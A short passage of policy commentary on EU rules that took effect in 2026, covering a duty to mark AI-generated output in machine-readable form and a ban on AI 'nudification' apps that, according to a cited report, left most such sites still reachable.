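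A separate duty took effect on the same day. Jarovsky reports that providers whose generators were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. This could help investigators trace pictures and count them more reliably, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making them.

The ban had little visible effect at first. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. One day is too short to judge a law, and the fact that a site is online doesn't show how many people use it. But these sites exist to make the pictures the law forbids. Better safety training won't stop operators who don't want to use it, so the authorities will have to act against the sites themselves.
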